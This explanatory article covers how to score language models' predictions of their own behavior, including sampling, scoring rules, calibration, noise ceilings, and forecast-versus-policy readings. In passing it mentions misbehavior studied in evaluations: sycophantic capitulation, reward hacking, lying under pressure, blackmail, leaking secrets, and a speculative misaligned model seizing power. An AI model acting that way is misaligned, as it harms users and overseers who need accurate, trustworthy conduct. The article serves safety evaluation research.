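# Scoring artifacts when language models predict their own future behavior

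## What does it mean for a language model to predict its own behavior?

A self-prediction is a language model's advance statement of what it will do or how often. For example, a researcher might ask a chat assistant how often it would insult a rude customer, then test it with a few hundred simulated rude customers. The measured rate is the share of runs in which the assistant shows the behavior. Researchers often find a gap between the predicted and measured rates. Part of that gap can arise when the question and the test cover different things.

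Safety evaluators would like to rely on self-predictions where testing is hard. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, a blog post whose author labels it exploratory and speculative, raises a second worry, that a misaligned model might not foresee its own conduct. "Misaligned" here means that the model pursues goals coherently and would behave egregiously in some situations. Such a model might behave well until it meets an obvious chance to seize power, and be unable to anticipate what it would do then. A lie detector would not flag its denial of any such intention, because the denial would be sincere. The post estimates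 a 4.5% chance that a misaligned AI is in this position by multiplying three guesses: 25% for poor introspection, 30% for poor reflection on its own past and likely future behavior, and 60% for humans being able to investigate the model's goals when the model cannot.

### One prompt, many replies

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a reply, software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The reply to a fixed prompt is therefore a random variable, and *Prεεmpt* (2025), a paper on sanitizing sensitive prompts, defines it that way. A single conversation shows one draw from the distribution of possible replies.

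How much a model's replies to the same prompt vary depends on the sampling rule. Under greedy decoding, or temperature 0, the software always picks the likeliest next token, so the reply is nearly the same each time. Higher temperatures let in less likely tokens. Even under greedy decoding, the precision of the arithmetic can affect results. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran one model in lower-precision arithmetic, changing nothing else, and about one in ten graded outcomes changed.

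Greedy decoding can also hide a behavior completely. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, study how often models cave when a user objects. They note that a model that caves in 20% of draws is still most likely to stand firm, so a test that scores only the most likely reply would give a rate of 0%. To avoid this, they drew 20 replies per question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, took 21 verdicts from each model on each of 240 short moral stories. Most stories got the same verdict all 21 times, while a few split a model's draws almost evenly. Even 21 matching draws leave some doubt, because they are compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite verdict.

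People who design prompts have learned from experience that a few runs can miss rare replies. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find such replies.

A language model can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to reproduce it when sampled. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions collapsed to a single answer over repeated calls, even at other temperatures, yet described the same distribution accurately when asked for it in one call. The comparison was with human survey data, so the result does not bear directly on self-knowledge.

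A self-prediction is one of these sampled replies. The evaluator usually asks for it in one conversation and measures the behavior in others. Unless the evaluator supplies a record of those other runs, the model has to base its answer on its training and the wording of the question. In their basic question, Blandfort and Pawar asked "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action, and the model had to reply with a single whole number. They asked this at temperature 0 but measured behavior over repeated samples, under each test's own settings. They concede that this difference can shift the level of the predictions, though it should have little effect on whether a model ranks situations correctly.

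### Three things to predict

The narrowest prediction target is a single response. In a task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), the model has to name the first, second or third word it will write when answering a given question at temperature 0, and the prediction is correct if it matches the word the model writes. Felix Binder and colleagues also used single responses when they fine-tuned models to predict their own behavior.

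An evaluator can instead ask the model to predict a rate over repeated runs of one prompt. One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations uses scenarios in which a model under threat can resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. They ran each of the 24 versions 20 times, so a measured rate of 25% means 5 runs out of 20. Some questions mention probabilities but don't ask for such a rate. Another task in *Me, Myself, and π* asks the model to predict the probabilities that its "future self" will state for two actions after reasoning through an ethical dilemma. The correct answer is the pair of numbers in that later reply, which need not match how often the model would choose each action.

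The broadest target is a rate over a family of situations. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of sycophancy (deferring to a user at the expense of accuracy), the model answers a multiple-choice exam question, a simulated user insists that a different option is correct, and the model answers again. The test uses 20 questions from each of 57 school and university subjects, and the rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. Each subject is one condition, the unit for which the evaluation measures a rate.

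A family rate is an average over questions, so models that behave differently on individual questions can have the same rate. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives way on question $i$, the rate over $n$ questions is $(p_1 + \dots + p_n)/n$. A rate of 30% could come from a model that gives way 30% of the time on every question, or from one that always gives way on 30 questions out of 100 and never on the other 70. The correct forecast of the family rate is the same for both models, but a forecaster of single responses can expect at most 70% accuracy on the first and could reach 100% on the second.

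The targets may also differ in what the model could know. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one response is present in the computation that produces it, so training could teach a model to read it out. They suggest that no single computation contains a rate across many contexts, because the rate depends on the model's behavior in other conversations, which are not in its context when it makes the prediction. They have not tested this interpretation of their results directly, but it gives a reason not to treat success on one target as evidence about another.

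### Words for describing a gap

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives many cases a 30% probability, the behavior should occur in about 30% of them. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases where the behavior is more likely above cases where it is less likely. A model can have either without the other. Suppose a model's measured rates of giving way are 30% in history, 40% in law and 50% in physics. Predictions of 5%, 10% and 15% rank the subjects correctly but are far too low. A flat prediction of 40% for all three matches the average but doesn't rank the subjects. Llama-3.3-70B made a flat prediction in Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, giving 0% for every subject.

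The reference class is the set of situations, runs or systems used to calculate a rate. The answer to "How often do you give way?" differs between trivia and medical advice, and differs again if the assistant has special instructions. The construal is the interpretation of a question that the answer responds to, which may not be the one the evaluator intended. When the construal differs from what is measured, the comparison can produce a scoring artifact, which is an apparent error in the self-prediction that comes from the mismatch or the scoring rule and would appear even if the model had complete information about its future behavior.

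### An invented example: the assistant that answers 0

Suppose an evaluator asks an assistant how many times out of 100 it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, and the assistant answers 0. The evaluator then objects to 100 quiz answers that the assistant got right, and the assistant gives way 30 times. At least five things could explain this gap besides sampling error, which is too small to account for it. With 100 independent cases and a true rate near 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 points.

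The assistant may not know its own habits, which would be a real failure of self-prediction. This is plausible because, as Blandfort and Pawar observe, nothing in a model's training rewards it for keeping track of its own tendencies. They also admit that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, where a model has the information but gives a false number.

The assistant's 0 could instead be a statement of policy. A night guard who is asked in how many of 100 shifts he would fall asleep may answer "none", meaning that sleeping on duty is out of the question. "Would" can refer to either a prediction or a policy. If the assistant was stating a standard it endorses rather than making a forecast, the 30 failures show only that it falls short of that standard.

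The question also didn't specify how the user objects. Even a single model has no one rate of reversal that covers every kind of objection, so the 0 may describe its behavior with a politer user than the one in the test. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) had six models, all since superseded, judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. A follow-up like "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of their verdicts, and a flat contradiction changed 15 to 34%. The wording also affects newer models, but which kind of objection has the larger effect varies by model. Huang and Zhang compared each objection with an otherwise identical conversation that lacked it. GPT-5-mini's rate of reversal rose by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently and by 4.7 when the user voiced hedged doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases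 were 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the doubt. In the small open models that Gupta and colleagues tested, naming a rival answer raised the share of replies that ended on the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 points.

The evaluator may also have tested a different system from the one that made the prediction. Most deployed assistants run under a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the operator places before the conversation. If the assistant made its prediction under a prompt that stresses accuracy and the test used a bare one, the predicted and measured rates describe different systems. The prompt can have a large effect. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) put eight current models through simulated conversations with persistent users. A system prompt that put accuracy first lowered the rate of sycophantic failure in all eight, and GPT-6-Astra's rate fell from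 27.4% to 3.1%. Rerunning the same test changed these rates by only 3 to 5 points.

Finally, the grader has to decide what counts as giving way. Suppose that in 18 of the 30 cases the assistant replied that sources differ and it could not be sure, and that in the other 12 it adopted the user's wrong answer. If the assistant took "abandon" to mean adopting another answer, the fair comparison is 0 against 12. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) counted these outcomes separately in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer in 43.1% of cases and dropped its answer without choosing another in 8.2%, so a grader who merged the two would have reported 51.4%. In their later study of eight models, they found that at least half of the apparent withdrawals were not withdrawals. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it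 had no friends, and the grader had counted this as a withdrawal.

Graders also miss capitulation. A program that searches the reply for the correct answer will find "Mars" in "it's not Mars, it's Venus" and record that the model kept its answer. In the two small models of the earlier study, this kind of matching missed 18 and 24 points of capitulation that a second language model detected when used as a judge.

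If an assistant mispredicts its behavior because it doesn't know how it will behave, the prediction itself is at fault. The gap between the predicted and measured rates is a scoring artifact if it arises because the assistant took the question to be about policy, imagined a politer user or a different system prompt, or was scored by a stricter grader than it assumed. Several of these can contribute to the same gap. But even when there is a mismatch, the prediction may still be wrong. If the assistant predicted a rate of 0 for mild objections, then mild objections should change almost no verdicts, yet in Jittham's test they changed as many as 11%. If it predicted 0 for an assistant instructed to put accuracy first, the rate under such instructions should also be near 0, yet Kimi K3, one of the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, still failed in 22.3% of conversations.

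Researchers can test this by asking again, this time for a forecast, and specifying the objection, the system prompt and the grading rule. If the hypothetical assistant still answers 0, those mismatches cannot explain the gap. If it now answers 25, they probably explain most of it, although some of the improvement may come from the extra information in the question. Mismatches can also make a model's predictions look more accurate than they are. If an assistant answers 30 while assuming mild objections, and then gives in to harsh ones 30 times in 100, its prediction will appear perfect even though it was about a different situation.

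## How should a self-prediction be scored?

Even when the question and the test match exactly, the evaluator has to choose a scoring rule, a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. Under some common rules, a model that reports its own habits with perfect accuracy scores worse than one that reports not having them.

Let $p$ be the true rate at which the assistant in the invented example gives way, and suppose $p = 0.3$. Let $q$ be the rate the assistant states, and let $y$ be 1 if it gives way in a given run and 0 if it doesn't.

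### Scoring single runs

The Brier score of a prediction is $(q-y)^2$. The log score is $-\ln q$ if the behavior occurs and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Absolute error is $|q-y|$. Lower is better for all three, and the evaluator averages each score over many runs.

Since the behavior occurs with probability $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The stated rate affects only the first term, which vanishes when $q=p$. With a true rate of 0.3, the assistant can expect a score of 0.21 if it says 0.3 and 0.30 if it says 0. The expected absolute error is

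$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q,$$

which is a straight line in $q$. If $p$ is below one half, the line slopes upward and the best possible answer is 0. The assistant can expect an error of 0.42 if it tells the truth and 0.30 if it says that it never gives way.

| Stated rate (true rate 0.3) | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error on single runs | Absolute error against the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
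| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extends this definition to forecasts of any kind. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. Absolute error on single outcomes is not proper, because it favors a forecast of 0 or 1 unless the forecaster thinks the odds are exactly even (Jolliffe and Stephenson, *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*).

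Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed the same problem in weather forecasting. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no incentive for "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected. In his example it rains on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by forecasting a 0.3 probability of rain every time. He gives the score as 0.42 because his formula adds up the errors for rain and for no rain. The modern version counts only one of them and gives 0.21.

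The two proper scores differ most in how they treat a prediction of 0. Under the log score, a model that predicts 0 and then shows the behavior once has an infinite average penalty, however many runs follow. Evaluators can avoid this by replacing 0 with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they pick. With a true rate of 0.3, the average penalty is 1.39 if they replace 0 with 0.01 and 2.07 if they replace it with 0.001. Grading errors also distort the log score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when some outcomes are mislabeled, a forecaster can improve its log score by keeping its stated probabilities away from 0 and 1. A model that correctly predicts it will never show the behavior would be penalized if the grader misread a single reply.

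### Scoring against a measured rate

An evaluator with many runs can instead compare the stated rate with the measured rate. Absolute error then works much better, because the target is a number near 0.3 rather than 0 or 1. With 20 runs, the assistant's expected error is 0.08 if it says 0.3, all from sampling noise, and 0.30 if it says 0. Blandfort and Pawar use absolute error this way, averaging it over conditions. They also report the signed bias, the average of predicted minus measured rates, which shows whether the predictions tend to be too low.

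*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains why the target matters. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error by reporting their median. If a behavior's true rate is 0.3, the median outcome is 0 for a single run but 0.30 for the measured rate over 20 runs. The same problem still occurs with rare behaviors. If the true rate is below about 3.4%, more than half of all 20-run tests will contain no instance of the behavior, so 0 is again the best answer under absolute error.

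Squared error and absolute error can also favor different answers when the model is unsure of its own rate. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that it never shows a behavior and a 40% chance that it shows it three times in four. The mean of its beliefs is 0.3 and the median is 0, so squared error favors the answer 0.3 and absolute error favors 0. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a pessimist who predicted 0.05 every day had a slightly lower absolute error than a statistician who knew the process and predicted its true mean (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance, or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and using a rule that fits it.

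### A share of people reported as a probability

The same difficulty has come up with forecasts by human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a forecasting panel of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked, in effect, what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's white paper first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A footnote instead described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose it.

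The share and the probability can differ considerably. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% to choose it if not. Her mean forecast of the share is $0.23 \times 0.85 + 0.77 \times 0.15$, or 31%, and her median forecast is 15%. The institute scores this question by squared error, so she should answer 31% rather than 23%.

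It's unlikely that every panelist worked this out. At least one later said that he had estimated the probability of rapid progress, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions. The institute chose its unusual wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but they can count the panel's votes. A language model can misread a question in the same way. "How likely is it that you are a model that blackmails people?" and "In what share of these runs would you resort to blackmail?" both call for a percentage, but the right answers may differ widely.

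### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the task. To separate them, an evaluator can sort the runs into groups that received the same stated rate. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ runs, with stated rate $q_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$, and let $\bar{o}$ be the frequency over all runs. Then the average Brier score equals

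$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the predictions sort the runs into groups where the behavior is more or less common, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the behavior is overall, and no prediction can change it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) credits Jochen Bröcker with showing in 2009 that every proper score splits into a calibration term and a remainder.

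With the earlier invented rates of 30% for history, 40% for law and 50% for physics, and equally many questions in each subject, the average rate is 40%, so uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

| Predictions for history, law, physics | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.092 | 0.007 | 0.325 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 0 | 0.007 | 0.233 |

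When a model's rates of a behavior are similar across situations, the Brier score barely rewards knowing which situations are riskier. If the rates are all near 40%, a perfect forecaster scores only slightly better than one that always predicts 40%. A predictor that ranks the situations perfectly but understates every rate can score far worse than either.

The uncertainty term also makes it misleading to compare Brier scores between behaviors. A model that always states the correct overall rate scores 0.21 on a behavior with a rate of 30% and 0.02 on one with a rate of 2%, though it knows no more about the second. Paleka and colleagues show how this affects an average over a mixed set of questions, half about coin flips and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only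 the base rate of the rare events but lowers its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, at about 0.10. A safety evaluator, who often cares most about rare behaviors, would probably prefer the first forecaster.

A common correction is the skill score, $1 - B/B_{\text{ref}}$, where $B$ is the model's Brier score and $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the Brier score of a simple reference forecast, such as the overall rate. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that score the same as the reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, which means a model can sometimes improve its expected score by hedging, or reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. For the Brier score, the benefit of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

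### Expected calibration error

Some evaluators report calibration alone, usually as expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar{q}_k - o_k \rvert,$$

where $\bar{q}_k$ is the average stated probability in bin $k$ and $o_k$ is the share of cases in the bin where the behavior occurred. A value of 0.05 means that stated and observed figures differ by 5 points on average.

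This number depends on the bins and the amount of data. If a bin holds 20 runs with a true rate of 0.3, and a model predicts 0.3 for each, the expected gap is 0.08 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 200 runs in the bin, it falls to about 0.03. Gaps in different bins can't cancel because the formula takes absolute values. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions in 15 bins, and the formula consistently gave large errors. They found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

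Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model predicts 20% where its true rate is 40%, and 40% where its true rate is 20%. If both sets of predictions are the same size and fall in one wide bin, the average prediction and the average true rate are both 30%, so the calibration error is 0. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins requires eight times as much data.

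Statisticians have better estimators of calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions, which had lower bias than bins of equal width. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives a corrected estimator that needs samples in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, while the usual estimator needs samples in proportion to the number of bins. Berta and colleagues avoid bins by training a second model to correct the stated probabilities and measuring how much the correction helps on data it hasn't seen. On average, their estimate does not exceed the true error.

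Calibration error, even when measured exactly, is a poor measure of how useful predictions are. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else, and her calibration error is about 0.01. The Brier score, where lower is better, more sensibly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

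### Yes-or-no predictions

Many evaluators ask the model whether it will show the behavior, rather than at what rate, then run it once and count how often the answer was right. If the behavior occurs with probability $p$ and the model answers "yes" with probability $s$, it is right with probability $sp + (1-s)(1-p)$. This is linear in $s$, so accuracy is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer, and it cannot exceed $\max(p, 1-p)$. For a set of prompts, the limit is the average of $\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$.

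If the true rate is 0.3, a model that estimates its own rate perfectly will therefore predict "no" every time. It will be right in 70% of runs and miss every run in which the behavior occurs. A model that estimated its rate as zero would get exactly the same score, so the test can't distinguish the two.

A model that predicted its reply by simulating it would do even worse. If the simulation were an independent draw from the same distribution as the real reply, the two would agree $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Evaluators could easily take this accuracy as evidence of poor self-knowledge, when the model's only mistake was to report one draw instead of the likelier outcome.

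Accuracy also confuses the ability to tell cases apart with a general leaning toward "yes" or "no". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. The hit rate $H$ is the share of runs with the behavior for which the model had predicted it, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of runs without the behavior for which the model had predicted it anyway. Sensitivity and criterion are

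$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a leaning toward predicting the behavior.

Suppose one model has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and another has 70% and 10%. Both have a $d'$ of 1.81, but the first has a criterion of −0.38 and the second +0.38. If the behavior occurs in a fifth of runs, the first model's predictions are right 74% of the time and the second's 86%. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) found that Llama 3.1 405B had about the same $d'$ as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its predictions were right only 80% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Sonnet, because it predicted refusal too often.

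Variable behavior also limits the sensitivity, $d'$, that a perfect self-model can reach. If half the prompts have a true rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.3, a perfect self-model says "yes" to the first half and "no" to the second. Its hit rate is 75%, its false alarm rate is 12.5%, and its $d'$ is only 1.8. For a model that always says "no", $d'$ is undefined because both rates are 0 and $z(0)$ is minus infinity.

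### Correlation across conditions

When an evaluation covers many conditions, the evaluator may mainly want to know whether the model can tell which are riskier. Blandfort and Pawar's main score for this is the Pearson correlation between predicted rates $q_i$ and measured rates $m_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}.$$

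Correlation does not depend on the overall level or scale of the predictions. The predictions 5%, 10% and 15% for true rates of 30%, 40% and 50% came last under the Brier score, but their correlation with the true rates is 1.

If a model gives the same answer for every condition, $q_i - \bar{q}$ is always 0 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, so the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar score such an answer as 0 because it provides no usable ordering. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank situations by risk, but it affects how to read the averages. A constant 0% and a constant 40% get the same score, though in the example the first is off by 40 points on average and the second by about 7. Random guesses would also score 0 on average.

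When constant self-reports count as zero, an average correlation can be low because the models ranked conditions badly or because many of them gave every condition the same answer. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons, 29% of the combinations of model and evaluation had constant self-reports and the average correlation was 0.11, which implies an average of about 0.15 where the answers varied. Leaving out the constant answers also biases the average, because a method scores higher if its answers are constant where it would otherwise do worst. It's more informative to publish the number of constant answers next to the average.

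A tiny change to a constant answer can also change the score a lot. If a model answers 0%, 0% and 0% for history, law and physics, it scores 0. If it answers 0%, 0% and 1%, its correlation with the true rates is 0.87. The absolute error hardly changes, which is a good reason to report it as well.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor won't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain sampling noise. Let $p_i$ be the true rate in condition $i$. The measured rate over $n$ independent runs is $m_i = p_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages 0 and has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. A perfect predictor states $p_i$. Since the errors are unrelated to the true rates, the covariance between $p_i$ and $m_i$ is just the variance of the true rates, $\sigma^2$, and the correlation is

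$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}},$$

where the bar denotes an average over conditions. This is the noise ceiling.

Suppose the true rates $p$ have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The average of $p(1-p)$ is the mean of $p$ minus the mean of $p^2$, or $0.3 - (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.20$.

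| Runs per condition | Noise variance | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.91 |

With 10 runs per condition, a correlation of 0.5 would be close to the highest possible. Dividing the observed correlation by the highest possible correlation gives an estimate of the correlation with the true rates, which is 0.87 here.

Evaluators don't know the true rates, so they have to estimate the ceiling. Two independent measurements of the same conditions correlate at $r_{\max}^2$, so Blandfort and Pawar simulate 300 pairs of repeat measurements from each set of measured rates, average the correlations between them, and take the square root. They drop any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below 0.71, where noise accounts for more than half the variance. They also drop those where the measured behavior never varies, because there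 is nothing to rank.

These estimates can be too high or too low. Measured rates contain noise, so they are more spread out than the true rates. In the example with 10 runs, an evaluator who treated the measured rates as true and simulated new samples of the same size would get a ceiling of about 0.79 instead of 0.58. The evaluator would then judge the self-predictions too harshly.

The formula can also underestimate the ceiling if the test uses a fixed set of questions. Imagine a model that always gives way on 6 of 20 questions and never on the other 14. Repeating the test would give 30% every time, but the formula assumes a standard error of about 10 points. Whether that error is real depends on what the model was asked to predict. If it had to predict its rate for history questions in general, the choice of those 20 questions is a source of error. If it saw the exact 20 questions, it could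 in principle have predicted 30% with certainty, so its true ceiling is higher than the formula gives.

A noise ceiling is the score a perfect predictor would get on average over many conditions, but with few conditions, chance can change a correlation a lot. Blandfort and Pawar's test sets have between 7 and 33 conditions per model. If predictions were unrelated to behavior, their correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.41 with 7 conditions and about 0.18 with 33. A correlation of 0.4 for a single model on 7 conditions is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, even if the noise ceiling is close to 1.

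## Do models answer with a forecast or with a statement of policy?

"Would you lie to a customer who kept pressing you?" can be heard as a request for a forecast, a decision or a norm. To give a forecast, a person estimates how often they would lie. To give a decision, they make up their mind and report the result, perhaps "No, I won't." To give a norm, they say what someone in that position ought to do. Decisions and norms are statements of policy rather than estimates, like the night guard's "none".

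People usually answer questions about their own future behavior by deciding what to do. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White imagines a friend who comes into money and, when you ask about his plans, predicts that he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but he is only reporting what anyone who knows him would expect. White thinks something is wrong with this attitude, because the friend is speculating about conduct that is his to decide.

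Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that predicting your own choice does not help you make it. If you are deciding whether to get up and judge that you will probably stay in bed, that probability gives you no reason to do either, since you can change it by choosing. White accepts the argument but points out that it covers only the choice you are making now. If your phone calls with your mother tend to end with you saying something cruel, you may have good reason to send an email instead, even though you would be responsible for whatever you said on the phone. White objects to using a prediction as an excuse, as when a man who is bad at keeping secrets reveals one today because he would probably reveal it eventually.

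An evaluator's question resembles the phone call more than getting out of bed, because it concerns behavior in other conversations. A forecast is therefore a reasonable answer, and a decision is a poor substitute. As White says of the phone call, resolving to be kind doesn't settle what you will say if you are likely to abandon the resolution under provocation. A person at least remembers the resolution, but a model's "I would not" is normally absent from the later conversations in which the evaluator tests it, so it is good evidence only if the same training produces both the statement and the behavior.

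### The same question about two subjects

An evaluator can test whether models answer with a forecast or a statement of policy by also asking them about other AI agents. A model can decide what it will do itself, but it can only estimate what AI agents in general will do. In a September 2026 study, Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often "you" would take an action, then asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general". They tested twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with reasoning off and with a little reasoning.

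Three of the nine evaluations use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One measures the model's accuracy, and another is the sycophancy test described earlier. The third, on reward hacking, offers the most points for an option the model believes is wrong and counts how often the model picks it. MASK tests for lying by pressuring the model to assert something it doesn't believe. PropensityBench gives an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one, then increases the pressure to use the forbidden one. Two evaluations use τ²-bench, in which the model acts as an airline's agent and customers demand things the airline's policy forbids. One counts the forbidden changes the model makes, and the other counts how often it transfers the customer to a human. DiscrimEval compares decisions such as loan approvals across demographic groups. The last evaluation uses the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal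 inaction.

Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompt settings on one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the predictions once on a separate set. When models had only a description of the situation, their answers about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior, compared with 0.16 for their answers about AI agents in general.

Those two questions differed in more than their subject. The generic one had an extra introduction and asked about 100 agents facing the same situation, while the other asked about 100 situations. Models may give graded answers to any question about a population, whether or not it is about them. The generic question's description also still addressed the model as "you", so a model might have answered by imagining itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared five versions. They used the six smaller models, eight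 of the evaluations and the development conditions, so these correlations are not comparable with the 0.04 and 0.16 above.

| Version | Description addressed to | Final question about | Answers of exactly 0 | Model–evaluation pairs with one constant answer | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "you" | you | 72% | 29% | 0.11 |
| B | "you" | a capable AI assistant | 49% | 12% | 0.19 |
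| C | no one (third person) | you | 75% | 35% | 0.07 |
| D | no one (third person) | a capable AI assistant | 54% | 17% | 0.06 |
| E | "you", with the extra introduction | 100 capable AI agents | 49% | 6% | 0.18 |

Version B differs from version A only in the subject of the final question, and the share of zeros falls from 72% to 49%. Version E, the original generic question, has the same share of zeros as B and almost the same correlation, so the extra introduction and the 100 agents make little difference. Changing the subject also lowers the share of zeros when the description never mentions "you", from 75% in version C to 54% in version D.

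The effect on correlation is less clear. Version A scored 0.08 lower than version B (95% interval −0.16 to −0.01). Constant answers, which count as 0, explain only part of this gap, since it is still about 0.06 without them. The gap disappeared between the third-person versions, with C scoring 0.01 higher than D (−0.06 to +0.08). But neither of those versions predicted much, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Rewriting the description in the third person had cut the generic question's correlation from 0.19 to 0.06, and Blandfort and Pawar call the rewrite a worse prompt. Their repeat of the experiment with the exact test items is more convincing, because every version predicted moderately well. They found no detectable effect of the subject there either.

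A 0 on its own doesn't show why the model gave it. In the repeat with exact items, some replies included reasons, and Blandfort and Pawar read those that changed most between versions. A model would reply "I would not" and give 0 when asked about "you", but when asked the generic question, it reasoned that a typical assistant gives great weight to the user's confidence, and predicted 100. When models gave graded answers about "you", they wrote as if about a population, for example that "some instances of the AI would succumb".

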